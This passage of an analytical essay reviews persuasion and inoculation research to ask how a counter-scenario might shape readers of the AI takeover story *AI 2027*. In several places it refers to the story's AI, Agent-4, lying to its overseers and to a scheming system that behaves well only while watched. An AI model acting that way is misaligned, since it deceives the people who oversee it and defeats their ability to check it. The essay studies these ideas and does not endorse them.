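The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Szybillo and Heslin (1973) applied inoculation to a controversial issue in marketing and found that supportive and refutational defences both produced resistance, as McGuire's prediction would suggest, but that refutational ones produced more. Vinson reports that Pryor and Steinfatt found both kinds of text completely protected strongly held beliefs. Pryor's explanation was that the old truisms were no longer truisms, since students now knew arguments on both sides. When Vinson pretested the toothbrushing belief in 1978, students gave it full marks on only 20 of 80 scales,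 whereas in McGuire's day more than 75 per cent had marked full agreement with his truisms. For weakly held beliefs, however, Pryor and Steinfatt found that supportive texts gave no protection, while refutations of the arguments in the attack worked both immediately and a week later.

A counter-scenario that only describes slow change might work fairly well for readers who are already confident that change will be slow and know the case against that view. It looks much less useful for readers with no firm opinion, who are probably the ones most writers on the subject hope to reach.

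### When the attack is a story

McGuire's attack messages were short and factual, whereas *AI 2027* is a story whose readers follow events at OpenBrain month by month and wait to find out how the committee will vote. Narrative researchers describe such readers as absorbed, or "transported". They are focused on the characters and what happens next, so they have less attention left for objections and less desire to stop and raise them.

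*Comparing the efficacy of narrative and didactic inoculation* (Zhang and Schmierbach, 2025) cites earlier research in which narrative techniques reduced counterarguing, or mentally arguing against a message, and made the message more persuasive. It also cites experiments on cancer screening. In one, people who watched breast cancer survivors tell their stories were more likely to remember facts about mammograms, see the disease as an important problem and say they would be screened. These short videos gave sound medical advice, but a story can persuade people whether or not its message is right.

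Absorption in a story is a problem for inoculation, which relies on counterarguing. A reader may remember that the 2027 date depends on the shape of one curve but never think of this objection while reading, because she is wondering what Agent-4 is hiding. Afterwards she may recall the objection and revise her view, or the feeling the story left may persist. An experimenter who measured her belief as soon as she finished reading would not find out which had happened.

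Stories can also distort estimates of probability. People sometimes judge a specific combination of events to be more likely than a more general event that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. A takeover story with specific dates encourages this error because its details make it easy to picture. Zhang and Schmierbach cite work by Biddlestone and colleagues, who found that using a story to inoculate people against the fallacy indirectly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This kind of inoculation could help readers of *AI 2027*, since it corrects a mistake in reasoning without telling them that AI takeover is unlikely.

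If stories make people less resistant to persuasion, a writer might also use one to inoculate them. Readers can resent a message that tells them what to think, and may then argue with the inoculation instead of the attack. A story could provoke less resentment and leave them more ready to argue against the attack later. It could also frighten them more than a plain explanation does, which should help if feeling threatened motivates people to defend their views. Zhang and Schmierbach therefore expected narrative inoculation to work better than didactic inoculation, which explains the same points without a plot.

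### The climate experiment

One study recruited 296 American adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read different versions of a web page warning that fake experts spread the claim that humans are not causing climate change, with advice on how to recognise such experts. The negative narrative version followed a character who failed to spot the deception, the positive narrative version followed a character who succeeded, and the didactic version had no story. The fourth group read about digital privacy instead.

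Everyone then saw the same attack, a social media post followed by a petition website where supposed climate scientists denied that humans cause climate change and called for more drilling to lower petrol prices. Participants had to stay on each page for at least a minute, and the study took 10 to 15 minutes.

| Outcome | Average across all participants | Probability of group differences this large by chance |
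| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat from misinformation | 5.09 | 1% |
| Counterarguing against the petition | 4.77 | 97% |
| Belief in climate misinformation | 2.66 | 69% |
| Credibility of the petition | 3.42 | 51% |
| Intention to share it | 2.11 | 35% |

Only threat differed, and in the opposite direction from the prediction. It averaged 5.58 after the didactic message, 4.95 after the negative story and 4.92 after the positive one. Zhang and Schmierbach report in the abstract that the didactic message differed significantly from both stories, but the comparison with the negative story just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The evidence for any overall difference is also weak, because they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and it favoured no difference in threat by about 17 to 1. They suggest that the stories had a weaker effect because people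 who read about somebody else being fooled may conclude that other people are the gullible ones. A story about a naive reader taken in by AI doom, or by AI optimism, could lead its audience to the same conclusion.

In the other four results, the inoculated groups did no better than the people who had read about digital privacy. These results don't show that stories and plain explanation work equally well, because the experiment cannot rank the messages if none of them worked.

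One possible reason nothing worked is the sample size. If the groups were about equal, each had about 74 people, and the difference between any two averages had a margin of error of roughly 0.32 standard deviations. The experiment had a fair chance of detecting an effect as large as the 0.43 that Banas and Rains found for inoculation compared with no treatment, but it could easily have missed one of 0.2. Another possible reason is that some measures left little room for improvement. Intention to share, for example, averaged 2.11 on a seven-point scale where 1 meant "very unlikely".

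The contrast between the messages may also have been too weak. When participants rated whether what they had read was like a story, the narratives averaged 5.67 and 5.45 and the didactic message averaged 4.20. The difference is clear, but the didactic message, which was meant to be plain, still had some narrative in it.

Zhang and Schmierbach put more weight on people's existing views. The 190 participants most concerned about climate change averaged 1.88 for belief in misinformation, compared with 3.99 among the other 106. The differences between messages were all much smaller. Zhang and Schmierbach also cite other disappointing results, including a 12-country experiment by Spampatti and colleagues in which six inoculation strategies failed to protect people from climate misinformation.

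The larger difficulty in applying the experiment to AI scenarios is that it used stories as the defence, against a petition backed by false expertise. For someone who reads a counter-scenario before *AI 2027*, the attack is itself a long story. The experiment doesn't show whether answers prepared in advance still work when the reader is absorbed in a plot. Learning to check a signatory's credentials would also help very little against the *AI 2027* team, because its members are who they say they are.

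*New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research* (Compton, Ivanov and Hester, 2022) cites studies in which an inoculation message could work better when its emotional character matched that of the attack. A defence against a frightening takeover story might therefore work better if it acknowledges fear than if it only gives a dry list of objections. However, the paper also cites evidence that fear, sadness and anger from an inoculation message persist after the attack, so a writer who scares readers to protect them may leave them afraid.

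### What to write, and how far the evidence reaches

The evidence favours a counter-scenario that states the main claims of the takeover story, answers each of them and then sets out its own account of the future. The strongest support is still the extra protection McGuire found when students read both kinds of defence. Szybillo and Heslin's result suggests that the refutations are also worth including when the issue is controversial. No evidence so far shows whether the answers should be told as a story.

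*AI 2027* offers a partial model for writers who want to use a story. Its "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying, dramatises an answer to the claim that overseers cannot prove what they suspect. A counter-scenario could do the same for the other claims, for instance by having a laboratory's research stall when its experiments run short of computing power. It would also need to explain why that would happen, because otherwise readers would see only that a different writer chose a different plot.

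It is much harder to predict how much inoculation would help than which form would work best. McGuire's students spent only minutes on each text, and the texts in the replication ran to no more than 800 words. *AI 2027* takes hours to read, which could strengthen or weaken the resistance. The reader has time to stop, look up an objection or talk to a friend, and if she reads over several days, she may start to collect reasons of her own, as McGuire supposed. But she also spends far longer with the characters and meets many more arguments that the defence left out. The experiment with the conspiracy film *Loose Change* is closer to this situation than any essay experiment, but a film keeps playing while the viewer thinks of an objection.

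McGuire's students also had no choice about what they read. He warned that it would be risky to apply his results to attacks that people seek out or get from friends. Many people who read *AI 2027* to the end will have sought it out or got it from a friend.

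## Reading before, reading after, and how long the effect lasts

Few readers choose the order in which they encounter rival AI futures. They may read *AI 2027* first or hear one of its critics first, and encounter the other view the same evening or months later. If a counter-scenario helped only people who read it first, it would not help the millions who have already read *AI 2027*.

Psychologists studied the effects of order long before anyone spoke of prebunking. Primacy is the advantage of whatever people read or hear first, and recency is the advantage of whatever comes last. Inoculation would produce a kind of primacy, because the first text weakens the second. Recency can result from forgetting alone, because people remember the second text better when someone asks for their opinion. According to *Primacy/Recency Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, many of the studies that followed the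 work of Carl Hovland's group at Yale in the 1950s found primacy, others found recency and some found neither.

### The gap and the wait

In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell suggested that whether the first or second message has more influence depends on the gap between the two messages and the wait between the second message and when people give their opinion. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited court transcripts from a claim for damages over a defective vaporizer, putting all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another. Some participants got the two blocks back to back and others a week apart, and they gave their opinions either immediately after the second block or a week later.

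To see what forgetting alone would do, suppose each block moves a person 10 points towards its own side and loses half its remaining effect every week. (These figures are invented.)

| Gap between blocks | Wait before the opinion | Effect left, first block | Effect left, second block | Which side had the advantage in 1959 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 10 | 10 | Neither, clearly |
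| None | One week | 5 | 5 | First |
| One week | None | 5 | 10 | Second |
| One week | One week | 2.5 | 5 | Neither, clearly |

Forgetting explains why the second block was more persuasive when people read it a week after the first and answered at once, and why that advantage was weaker after another week. It can't explain why the first block was more persuasive when people read both together and answered a week later, because both blocks were then equally old. Miller and Campbell tested participants' memory and found that it did not account for the advantage. Perhaps reading the first side changed how people took in the second, which is roughly what inoculation is supposed to do. The study can't confirm this, because its transcripts weren't written to refute anything in advance.

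Suppose the first text in the invented example also provides some inoculation, cutting the effect of the second from 10 points to 7. If a reader finishes both on the same day, the first text's effect is larger by 3 points. If the reader finishes the second text a week after the first, the first text's effect has faded to 5 points, so the second's is larger by 2. The two effects are equal at a gap somewhere between three and four days.

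In the one-week case the inoculation is still working, because without it the second text would have led by 5. A reader who finishes with *AI 2027* can therefore end up leaning towards it and still have resisted it more than she would have without the inoculation. To detect that, a researcher has to compare her with someone who read only *AI 2027*, not just compare the two reading orders.

### Competing arguments when neither side is false

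*Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, reports experiments on legitimate arguments on both sides of policy questions, including the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law. Most prebunking experiments test a correction against a falsehood. Because Chong and Druckman used legitimate arguments on both sides, their paper is a better model for rival AI futures than most of the research on misinformation.

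When participants in the study received opposing arguments together, the arguments cancelled each other out. When they received the arguments days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the recent one because the effect of the earlier one had decayed. But people who weighed each argument deliberately as it arrived had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read earlier.

The exception may matter for long AI scenarios, which attract readers who like to work out what they think. Someone who finishes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and writes "takeover by 2040: 4 per cent" in a notebook has that estimate even if she later forgets the reasons for it. When she reads *AI 2027* in the spring, she may be less easily swayed because of it. Whether that is good depends on whether she still remembers her reasons, because without them she is defending only a number and may not properly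 consider an argument that ought to change it.

### Correcting a claim before or after

*Prevention is better than cure* (Jolley and Douglas, 2017) makes the strongest claim for presenting the rebuttal first. In the first of its two studies, 260 Americans read an article promoting conspiracy theories about vaccines, an article rebutting them, both articles in one order or the other, or nothing. They then imagined being the parent of an eight-month-old girl and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to have her vaccinated against a made-up disease.

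In both studies, the rebuttal raised the intention to vaccinate only when it came before the conspiracy article. Slides by Lewandowsky (2017) give averages of 5.50 for people who read nothing, 4.42 for those who read the conspiracy article, and 4.80 for those who read the article and then the rebuttal. On those figures, the late rebuttal recovered 0.38 of the 1.08 points lost, or about a third.

A late rebuttal may have helped a little, but the first study was too small to detect a small effect. Each group had only 50 to 55 people, so the difference between any two averages has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Finding a significant benefit in one order and no significant benefit in the other is also weaker evidence that order matters than finding a significant difference between the two orders.

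Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, reached the opposite conclusion with ten times as many people. Their 2,683 participants rated the accuracy of 36 headlines, half of them true. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it, while a control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

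Tags shown after headlines cut misclassification by 25.3 per cent compared with no tags, and tags shown alongside headlines cut it by 8.6 per cent. Tags shown before headlines increased misclassification by 6.6 per cent in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7 per cent in the other. Tags shown afterwards also raised belief in true headlines the most, so people had not simply become more suspicious of everything.

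Brashier and colleagues think a tag shown after the headline works as feedback. Someone who has just judged a headline accurate is slightly surprised to learn it is false, and surprises are easier to remember. Someone who sees "false" first may barely read the headline, and so not connect the label with its content.

However, a one-word tag contains no argument, and inoculation is supposed to work by giving people arguments. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* (Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer test. It used a full refutation of the claim that fair trade is a scam to benefit middlemen. The refutation cited evidence, warned about fake experts and explained why anecdotes mislead. Some participants read it before the misleading article, and others read the same text afterward. The experiment had 735 participants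 and took about 11 minutes.

On the main questionnaire, participants relied much less on the misleading claim whether they read the refutation before or after it. Compared with no refutation, the effect was d = 0.89 for refuting afterwards and 0.73 for refuting first, a difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). When participants wrote a tweet about fair trade, those who read the refutation afterwards were somewhat more positive (d = 0.24) and less likely to repeat the claim. Neither order had a clear effect on how much they would pay for fair-trade products. With so many measures, one or two small differences would not be surprising, and Tay and colleagues advise caution about individual results.

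In the largest of these comparisons, *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024) showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland an article making one false claim about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Prebunks and debunks both reduced agreement with the claim. Debunks reduced it slightly more, and they lowered the share of people willing to pass the article on approvingly by about 3 percentage points more than prebunks did. The two did equally well on the article's credibility and on willingness to share it in order to disagree.

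### Why the comparisons disagree

"Prebunk" meant very different things in these experiments. In the headline study it was a single tag. In the European study it was a warning about common misleading strategies, while the debunk could directly rebut a claim people had just read, so the content differed as well as the timing. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) notes that refutations appear to work better than up-front warnings. A study that compares an early warning with a late refutation will therefore tend to favour the refutation, whatever the effect of timing. This can't explain every disagreement, because two studies used the same refutation before and after the misinformation. Jolley and Douglas found a benefit only when it came first, while Tay and colleagues found no clear difference on their main questionnaire.

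Testing people immediately also favors the text they read last. In the fair-trade and European experiments, people who read the correction second answered questions about it while it was fresh, and recency alone might produce a small advantage like the one in these experiments. Recency can't explain the headline study, where a few seconds' difference in timing still mattered after a week.

Conspiracy theories may be a special case because believers can explain away any correction. For example, they would expect a health agency to deny the plot. This could make late rebuttals weak and early ones valuable, as Jolley and Douglas found. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association (APA), cites a systematic review in which prebunking also had larger effects than debunking against conspiracy theories.

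One argument in *AI 2027* weakens counter-evidence much as a conspiracy theory would, though the scenario is not a conspiracy theory. If a scheming system would behave well while people are watching, good behaviour does little to reassure a reader who has accepted the story. A counter-scenario that relies on how helpful and obedient today's models are would probably persuade her less after *AI 2027* than before it. The resemblance ends there, because the story also describes evidence that would settle the question, such as isolated copies of Agent-4 contradicting each other, and a critique of the timeline model doesn't depend on how any AI system behaves. The fair-trade experiment is a better guide to most of the dispute, and it suggests that a careful answer loses little or no force when read afterwards.

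### How a defence fades

Persuasion usually fades, according to Pratkanis, a psychologist who studied the rare cases in which a message becomes more persuasive with time. Defences against persuasion seem to fade too. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021), researchers put warnings before false political headlines and tracked people's beliefs for two weeks, and found that the warnings helped only briefly.

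*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how inoculation fades. Its five experiments, with 11,759 participants in all, tested people immediately and again up to about 30 days later. Some participants also got a booster, a second treatment around day 10. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated that the effect starts to fade after about two weeks.

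Their first experiment is the closest to reading one AI text and later another, because the delay came between the defence and the attack. People read a page that defended the scientific consensus on climate change and warned about a misleading petition. Different groups then read the petition immediately, about eight days later or about 29 days later, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. Without the defence, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%. When people read the defence just before the petition, the average rose from 84.7% to 92.1%.

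| Time between defence and attack | Effect compared with no defence (d) | Share of the immediate effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.74 | 100% |
| 8 days | 0.38 | 52% |
| 29 days | 0.28 | 38% |
| 29 days, with a repeat after about 10 days | 0.48 | 64% |

The effect halved in about a week and then fell more slowly, which is the usual pattern of forgetting. Reading the page twice seemed to help, but the difference from reading it once was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

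The other experiments taught people to recognise manipulative techniques. In the second, participants played *Bad News*, a game in which they run a fake-news operation. The game had a large immediate effect (d = 0.78), but after nine days the effect had shrunk to 0.24 and was no longer significant. Even with a booster game, it was not significant at 29 days. The remaining three experiments used short videos about emotional language, and a 30-second version could work as well as one of almost two minutes.

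The evidence on how quickly the videos' effect fades is inconsistent. Maertens and colleagues conclude that the effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster. Yet in the fifth experiment, people who saw the video once and got no booster still did better than the control group 29 days later (d = 0.23, against 0.30 immediately). This is probably because they had already taken the test on the first day, and answering the questions helped them remember the lesson.

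### Forgetting or losing interest

A defence might fade because people forget it or, as McGuire's emphasis on motivation would suggest, because they stop caring. In the fifth experiment, Maertens and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using three booster videos. The first repeated the original. The second used emotional music and warnings about manipulation to revive the sense of threat, but explained nothing. The third explained the techniques again to revive memory, without trying to alarm people.

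| Second video, about day 9 | Gain in memory over no booster (points out of 12) | Resistance at 29 days (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.23 |
| Threat only | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Repeat of the original | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Memory only | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The memory video did best, and the threat video added almost nothing. In all five experiments, what people remembered was among the best predictors of how well they resisted. Maertens and colleagues conclude that protection lasts mainly because of memory, and that motivation helps people learn in the first place.

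The evidence for memory is good, but the experiment is a poor test of motivation. The threat video failed to make people more motivated (d = 0.02), so the experiment couldn't show what greater motivation would do. The repeat also fits poorly with the memory explanation, because it improved recall at least as much as the memory video did but left people scarcely more resistant than those who got no booster. In the climate experiment, people read about the consensus in the defence and then had to estimate it in the test, so remembering the page was bound to help.

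Maertens and colleagues found that resistance fell fastest early on, which also counts against McGuire's idea that it grows for a while as people gather their own arguments. But McGuire saw growth only in protection against arguments the defence had not mentioned, and only in the first couple of days, which these experiments did not test.

The climate experiment lost about 48 per cent of the participants due to return after a month, the game experiment lost 47 per cent, and the fifth experiment lost 60 per cent over its month. Losses were similar across groups (within 10 percentage points), so comparisons between treatments are reasonably safe. The losses affected the game experiment most. It ended with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so it could have missed a modest lasting effect. The people who returned may also have been more conscientious than those who left, and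 may have remembered more.

### Both orders, at three distances

Suppose a reader with no settled view reads *AI 2027* and a counter-scenario that answers its main claims. She estimates the probability of an AI takeover as soon as she finishes the second text.

If she reads both on the same day, the order probably matters little. Tay and colleagues tested this directly with short texts about fair trade, McGuire found no difference between defending a belief before and after an attack, and opposing arguments cancelled out for Chong and Druckman's participants. Applying these results to AI scenarios is an inference, and the difference in length is its main weakness. The experiments took minutes, whereas someone who reads two long texts in a day may skim the second, which would favour the first for reasons unrelated to inoculation. Existing results differ on which text would have the advantage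 if somebody asked her again a week later. Miller and Campbell found an advantage for the first side after a week's wait, while Brashier and colleagues found one for corrections that came second.

If she reads the two texts a week apart, the second should influence her more. If the counter-scenario comes first, she should still resist *AI 2027* better than a friend who hasn't read the counter-scenario. In the climate experiment, about half of the immediate protection remained after eight days, and in the 2023 replication of McGuire's work, refutations read two to seven days earlier reduced the damage from an attack by a little over a third. She may still finish *AI 2027* more worried than she was that morning, because the story will be fresher in her mind than objections she read a week ago.

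If a reader starts with the story, part of its effect will have worn off before she opens the counter-scenario, and Chong and Druckman's results suggest she will lean towards the newer text. Those results come from short political arguments and may not apply here, since nobody has measured how fast the effect of a story this long fades. A researcher who surveyed readers of both orders immediately after the second text might conclude from each group that the text it read last is the more persuasive one.

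There is almost no evidence on how much a single text, read once, still protects readers after three months. In the climate experiment, protection fell by about a quarter between day 8 and day 29. If it kept falling at that rate, an effect of d = 0.28 at 29 days would be about 0.1 at 90 days, too small for most experiments to detect. This estimate is a guess based on two averages with wide margins of error. The APA statement reports protection lasting three months or more when people got brief reminders. A reader who finished the counter-scenario in January and did nothing to refresh it will therefore probably have little protection left when she reads *AI 2027* in April. If she instead read *AI 2027* in January and the counter-scenario in April, the arguments of *AI 2027* will have faded too, and the counter-scenario will have less to undo. The counter-scenario may also be less effective,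 because it is hard to weigh an answer to an argument one barely remembers.

The obvious remedy is a short reminder before the second text, and the booster experiments suggest that it should restate the reasons. Just telling the reader that a persuasive story is coming would probably add little. A reminder could also easily help only one side. For instance, if it repeats only titotal's objection to the date, a reader who has forgotten everything else may take that as an answer to the whole scenario.

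## How the reader's prior belief changes the effect

Nearly all of McGuire's students agreed with the truisms at the start, so he only had to measure how far an attack could move them. Readers of *AI 2027* include people who already expect an AI takeover, people who find the idea absurd and people who have never thought about it. The same counter-scenario could affect each group differently.

McGuire doubted that his results would hold for controversial beliefs, where he expected supportive texts to do better. He also expected that adding refutations to a supportive text would help less for these beliefs, because people who know their belief is disputed don't need a shock to take the text seriously. This weakens the case for a counter-scenario that combines support with refutation, since the best evidence for that combination comes from readers who had never had to defend what they believed.

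### Preventive and therapeutic inoculation

Preventive inoculation protects a belief a person already holds. Wong and Harrison, for example, studied young women who had a positive attitude towards the HPV vaccine but had not yet received any of its three doses. Some read an inoculation message, and a week later all read attacks on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. The inoculated women ended with more favourable attitudes than the others.

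Therapeutic inoculation gives the same kind of message to people who are undecided or already hold the opposing view. It aims to change their view and then protect the new one. Compton, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) defend the term in *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* by pointing out that some medical vaccines treat an illness the patient already has.

They also acknowledge the objection that a text which states people's objections, answers them and wins them over is just ordinary two-sided persuasion. This is partly a dispute about terminology, but it affects what an experiment has to measure. Suppose an opponent rates a belief at 4 out of 15, reads the message and then the attack, and finishes at 5. If the message raised her rating to 5 and the attack had no effect, she resisted the attack completely. If the message raised it to 7 and the attack then removed two of the three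 points gained, the message persuaded her well but she resisted the attack poorly. Only a rating taken between the two texts can distinguish these cases.

Michelle Wood's 2007 experiment tested inoculation on supporters, opponents and people with neutral views of agricultural biotechnology, which includes genetically modified food. The final sample had 558 people. One group read a message that raised and refuted three arguments against biotechnology, about inadequate testing, health risks and environmental risks. The control group read no message. Everyone then read an attack on biotechnology and gave their opinion.

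According to Compton and colleagues, inoculated people had more positive attitudes than the control group, whatever their initial attitude. The standardised regression coefficients were 0.22 for supporters, 0.18 for neutral participants and 0.19 for opponents. If about half of each group read the message, these correspond to d values of roughly 0.45, 0.37 and 0.39, close to the 0.43 that Banas and Rains found across many studies.

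For the opponents, though, the attack only repeated what they already believed, and Wood did not measure attitudes between the message and the attack. The results for threat also fit inoculation theory poorly. Threat increased among neutral participants (0.15) and most clearly among opponents (0.21). But for opponents, the message threatened their opposition to biotechnology. If people defend whichever belief feels vulnerable, opponents should have held that belief more firmly, but they moved away from it. Counterarguing rose marginally among supporters and neutral participants (0.06), and no rise was reported among opponents. I think persuasion explains the opponents' results better than inoculation does.

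Mason, Compton and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Prophylactic and Therapeutic Role of Inoculation*, tested inoculation against conspiracy theories in a two-phase experiment. Inoculated participants had more negative attitudes towards conspiracy theories in general, and in the second phase they scored lower on generic conspiracist belief, a readiness to suspect secret plots whatever the subject. Mason and colleagues interpret both results as signs of healing. They cite research suggesting that about half of Americans believe at least one conspiracy theory, so a general audience will include many of both believers and non-believers. A lower average shows healing only if believers became less convinced, because the average could also fall if doubters became more sceptical.

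The word "therapeutic" implies that the opposing view is an illness. This is reasonable for the claim that vaccines cause autism, but not for either forecast about AI.

### When the same text pushes readers apart

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) found that climate misinformation could push groups that already disagree further apart, and that inoculation could prevent this polarisation.

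Their second experiment had 392 American participants. Some read text from a real petition website, which claimed that more than 31,000 people with science degrees rejected human-caused global warming. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign, and over 99 per cent of the signatories had no expertise in climate science. Some participants first read a warning about an old cigarette advertisement in which 20,679 physicians endorsed a brand. This warning explained the trick of using fake experts and said that people used similar methods to cast doubt on climate science, but did not mention the petition.

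People who read neither text estimated on average that 54.5 per cent of climate scientists agreed that humans cause global warming. The average estimate was 44.5 per cent among people who read only the petition and 51.6 per cent among those who read the inoculation first. After reading the petition alone, strong supporters of free markets became less likely to accept human-caused warming, while people with little support for free markets became more likely to accept it. Among people who had read the inoculation first, the petition did not widen the gap between these groups, and they were slightly less divided than people who had read neither text.

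The evidence that inoculation changes the role of prior belief is uneven. For the estimated level of scientific agreement (p = 0.023) and acceptance of human-caused warming (p = 0.010), inoculation significantly changed how the petition's effect depended on free-market support. It did not do so for support for climate policy (p = 0.39), although Cook and colleagues include policy support in their conclusion. In their first experiment, which had 714 participants, the misinformation was a news article that gave contrarians equal space. Inoculation raised the average estimate of agreement from 63.5 to 70.0 per cent, about where it stood without the article, but did not significantly change the influence of free-market support on any of the six measures.

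In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (2024), Chun, Durbin and colleagues repeated the design of the second experiment with 3,007 Americans, split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans. They adapted the fake-experts text, added a paragraph on genetically modified food, and used one misleading petition on climate and another on genetically modified food. The climate petition lowered the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.087 points on a four-point scale without inoculation and by 0.054 with it. They conclude that inoculation failed to neutralise the misinformation, both overall and among Republicans.

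That conclusion is a little too strong. The difference between the two drops is 0.033 points, with a margin of error of about 0.063, so the inoculation may have done nothing or cancelled the petition's whole effect. The result for genetically modified food is just as uncertain. The petition moved beliefs so little that even 3,007 people were too few to measure protection against it. Chun and colleagues also cite a German replication by Schmid-Petri and Bürger, in which inoculation had only a small effect on climate beliefs, and only among some free-market supporters. Many of the Germans already held accurate beliefs, which left little to protect.

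Other climate studies found similar benefits across the political spectrum. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested 2,167 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). The petition largely cancelled the benefit of telling people about the scientific consensus, but inoculation preserved up to two-thirds of that benefit. The effect held for both Democrats and Republicans, according to the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*. Compton and colleagues conclude more broadly that inoculation doesn't seem to backfire on contested scientific issues. Two of the four researchers, van der Linden and Cook, had helped run several of the studies behind that conclusion.

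A year later, Amazeen, Krishna and Eschmann (2022) found an exception among 540 unvaccinated American adults. The messages were Facebook posts, which Van Witsen describes in *Changing COVID vaccine skepticism*. Some participants read a general warning about vaccine misinformation from Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known infectious disease expert. Others read a post from him giving specific reasons why COVID-19 vaccines were safe, and a control group read about sushi. An invented user then claimed that the vaccines had been developed too quickly to be safe.

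The specific message protected only people who already had favourable attitudes towards the vaccines. Sceptics who read it tended to rate the misinformation as more accurate. The general warning did not appear to harm sceptics and improved their views somewhat, though this benefit disappeared when they also received a debunking message. Distrust of Fauci can't be the whole explanation, because both messages came from him. The specific message may have backfired because it gave sceptics reasons they could argue with.

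This is a single study of a very divisive subject, and it doesn't outweigh the climate experiments. But it suggests a risk for a counter-scenario that refutes the takeover argument point by point, the form McGuire's results favour for people who already share the belief.

Polarisation can also result from sound reasoning. Suppose a laboratory announces that it has caught one of its models deceiving its testers. One reader puts the chance of takeover at 40 per cent and thinks such news is twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't, because it shows that models scheme. Her odds double from 2:3 to 4:3, or 57 per cent. Another reader starts at 10 per cent and thinks the news is half as likely in a world heading for takeover, because it shows that oversight works. His odds halve from 1:9 to 1:18, or about 5 per cent. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 52,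 though both did the arithmetic correctly. They disagree about what the announcement is evidence of, and a useful counter-scenario would address that disagreement.

### Whether human control of AI is still a truism

"AI will stay under human control" is no longer a truism for the public as a whole, because too many people have read a challenge to it in *AI 2027* alone. It may still be a truism for some people, and narrower beliefs may have been challenged less often. Many people have seen a film in which machines rebel but have never heard anyone argue that training rewards answers that only look honest.

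Opinion polls can only partly show what readers already believe. People who say they are worried about AI may be afraid of losing a job or of fraud. Asking whether AI might escape human control is more relevant, but someone who answers "no" may have read the takeover argument and have a reply to it, or may never have heard it. McGuire's theory describes the second kind of reader. Someone with no view may also give an answer because the pollster wants one.

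Pollsters looking for truisms would ask people how sure they are of a view, whether they have ever heard an argument against it, and what that argument was. The answers would still measure belief before an attack, and in McGuire's experiments that was a poor guide to how much belief remained afterwards.

### Three readers and two orders

The table gives my best guess at how a counter-scenario that answers the main takeover claims would affect three readers. I extrapolated from experiments on health, food and climate.

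| Reader at the start | Counter-scenario, then *AI 2027* | *AI 2027*, then counter-scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has never considered takeover | Slight doubt, then a limited rise in worry | A large rise in worry, then a recovery on the points answered |
| Undecided | Moves towards slow change, then part of the way back | Moves towards takeover, then part of the way back |
| Already expects takeover | A small fall in worry, or none, then a return | Little change, then a small fall or none |

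The first reader might be a retired teacher who assumes that people can always turn a computer off. If she starts with the counter-scenario, she learns about the danger together with some answers to it, which may make her a little less sure at first but should protect her later. A warning alone would be riskier. Wood and Quinn found that when a topic mattered little to people, warning them that someone was about to persuade them led them to agree before the message arrived. Telling the teacher only that she will face a frightening story meant to change her mind about AI could therefore move her toward its view before she reads it.

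A reader who starts with *AI 2027* meets arguments against a belief she has never defended. In McGuire's single-session experiment, refutations read after such arguments repaired only the damage done by the ones they answered, so her recovery will depend on how many of the four takeover claims the counter-scenario answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mostly gives arguments for her belief instead of refuting those claims, so it might reassure her less than its critics and admirers would expect.

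The undecided reader has no belief to protect, so whichever text she reads first simply persuades her. That text can then protect the view it gave her, and *AI 2027* can inoculate her against the counter-scenario as easily as the reverse. I expect reading order to matter most for her because she has the least else to go on. It may also determine whether she reads the second text at all. In Chun and colleagues' experiment, 73.4 per cent of inoculated people chose to read a reliable climate headline, compared with 63.6 per cent of the control group, mainly because inoculation put them off the unreliable ones. A reader who expects *AI 2027* to be alarmist may never open it, and she would then appear highly resistant to its arguments without having read them.

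For a reader who already expects takeover, the texts swap roles. The counter-scenario becomes the attack message, while *AI 2027* supports what she believes and answers some objections to it. Zhou and Shen (2025), in *Persistence of Misinformation*, treat a correction as a message that goes against the recipient's attitude and misinformation as one that agrees with it, a description that can also fit an agreeable message that is true. Opponents in Wood's study moved a little towards the message they disagreed with, while the vaccine sceptics moved away from theirs, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The same uncertainty applies to how *AI 2027* would affect a reader convinced that AI will remain a normal technology.

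Order should matter least for a reader who is already convinced. She has probably met the takeover argument before, so even a counter-scenario that she reads first in an experiment comes after it. If titotal's critique of the 2027 date doesn't change her estimate, her worry may never have depended on the date. She is entrenched if a sound answer to the claim about training and honesty doesn't change her estimate either.

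## When each side describes and warns against the other

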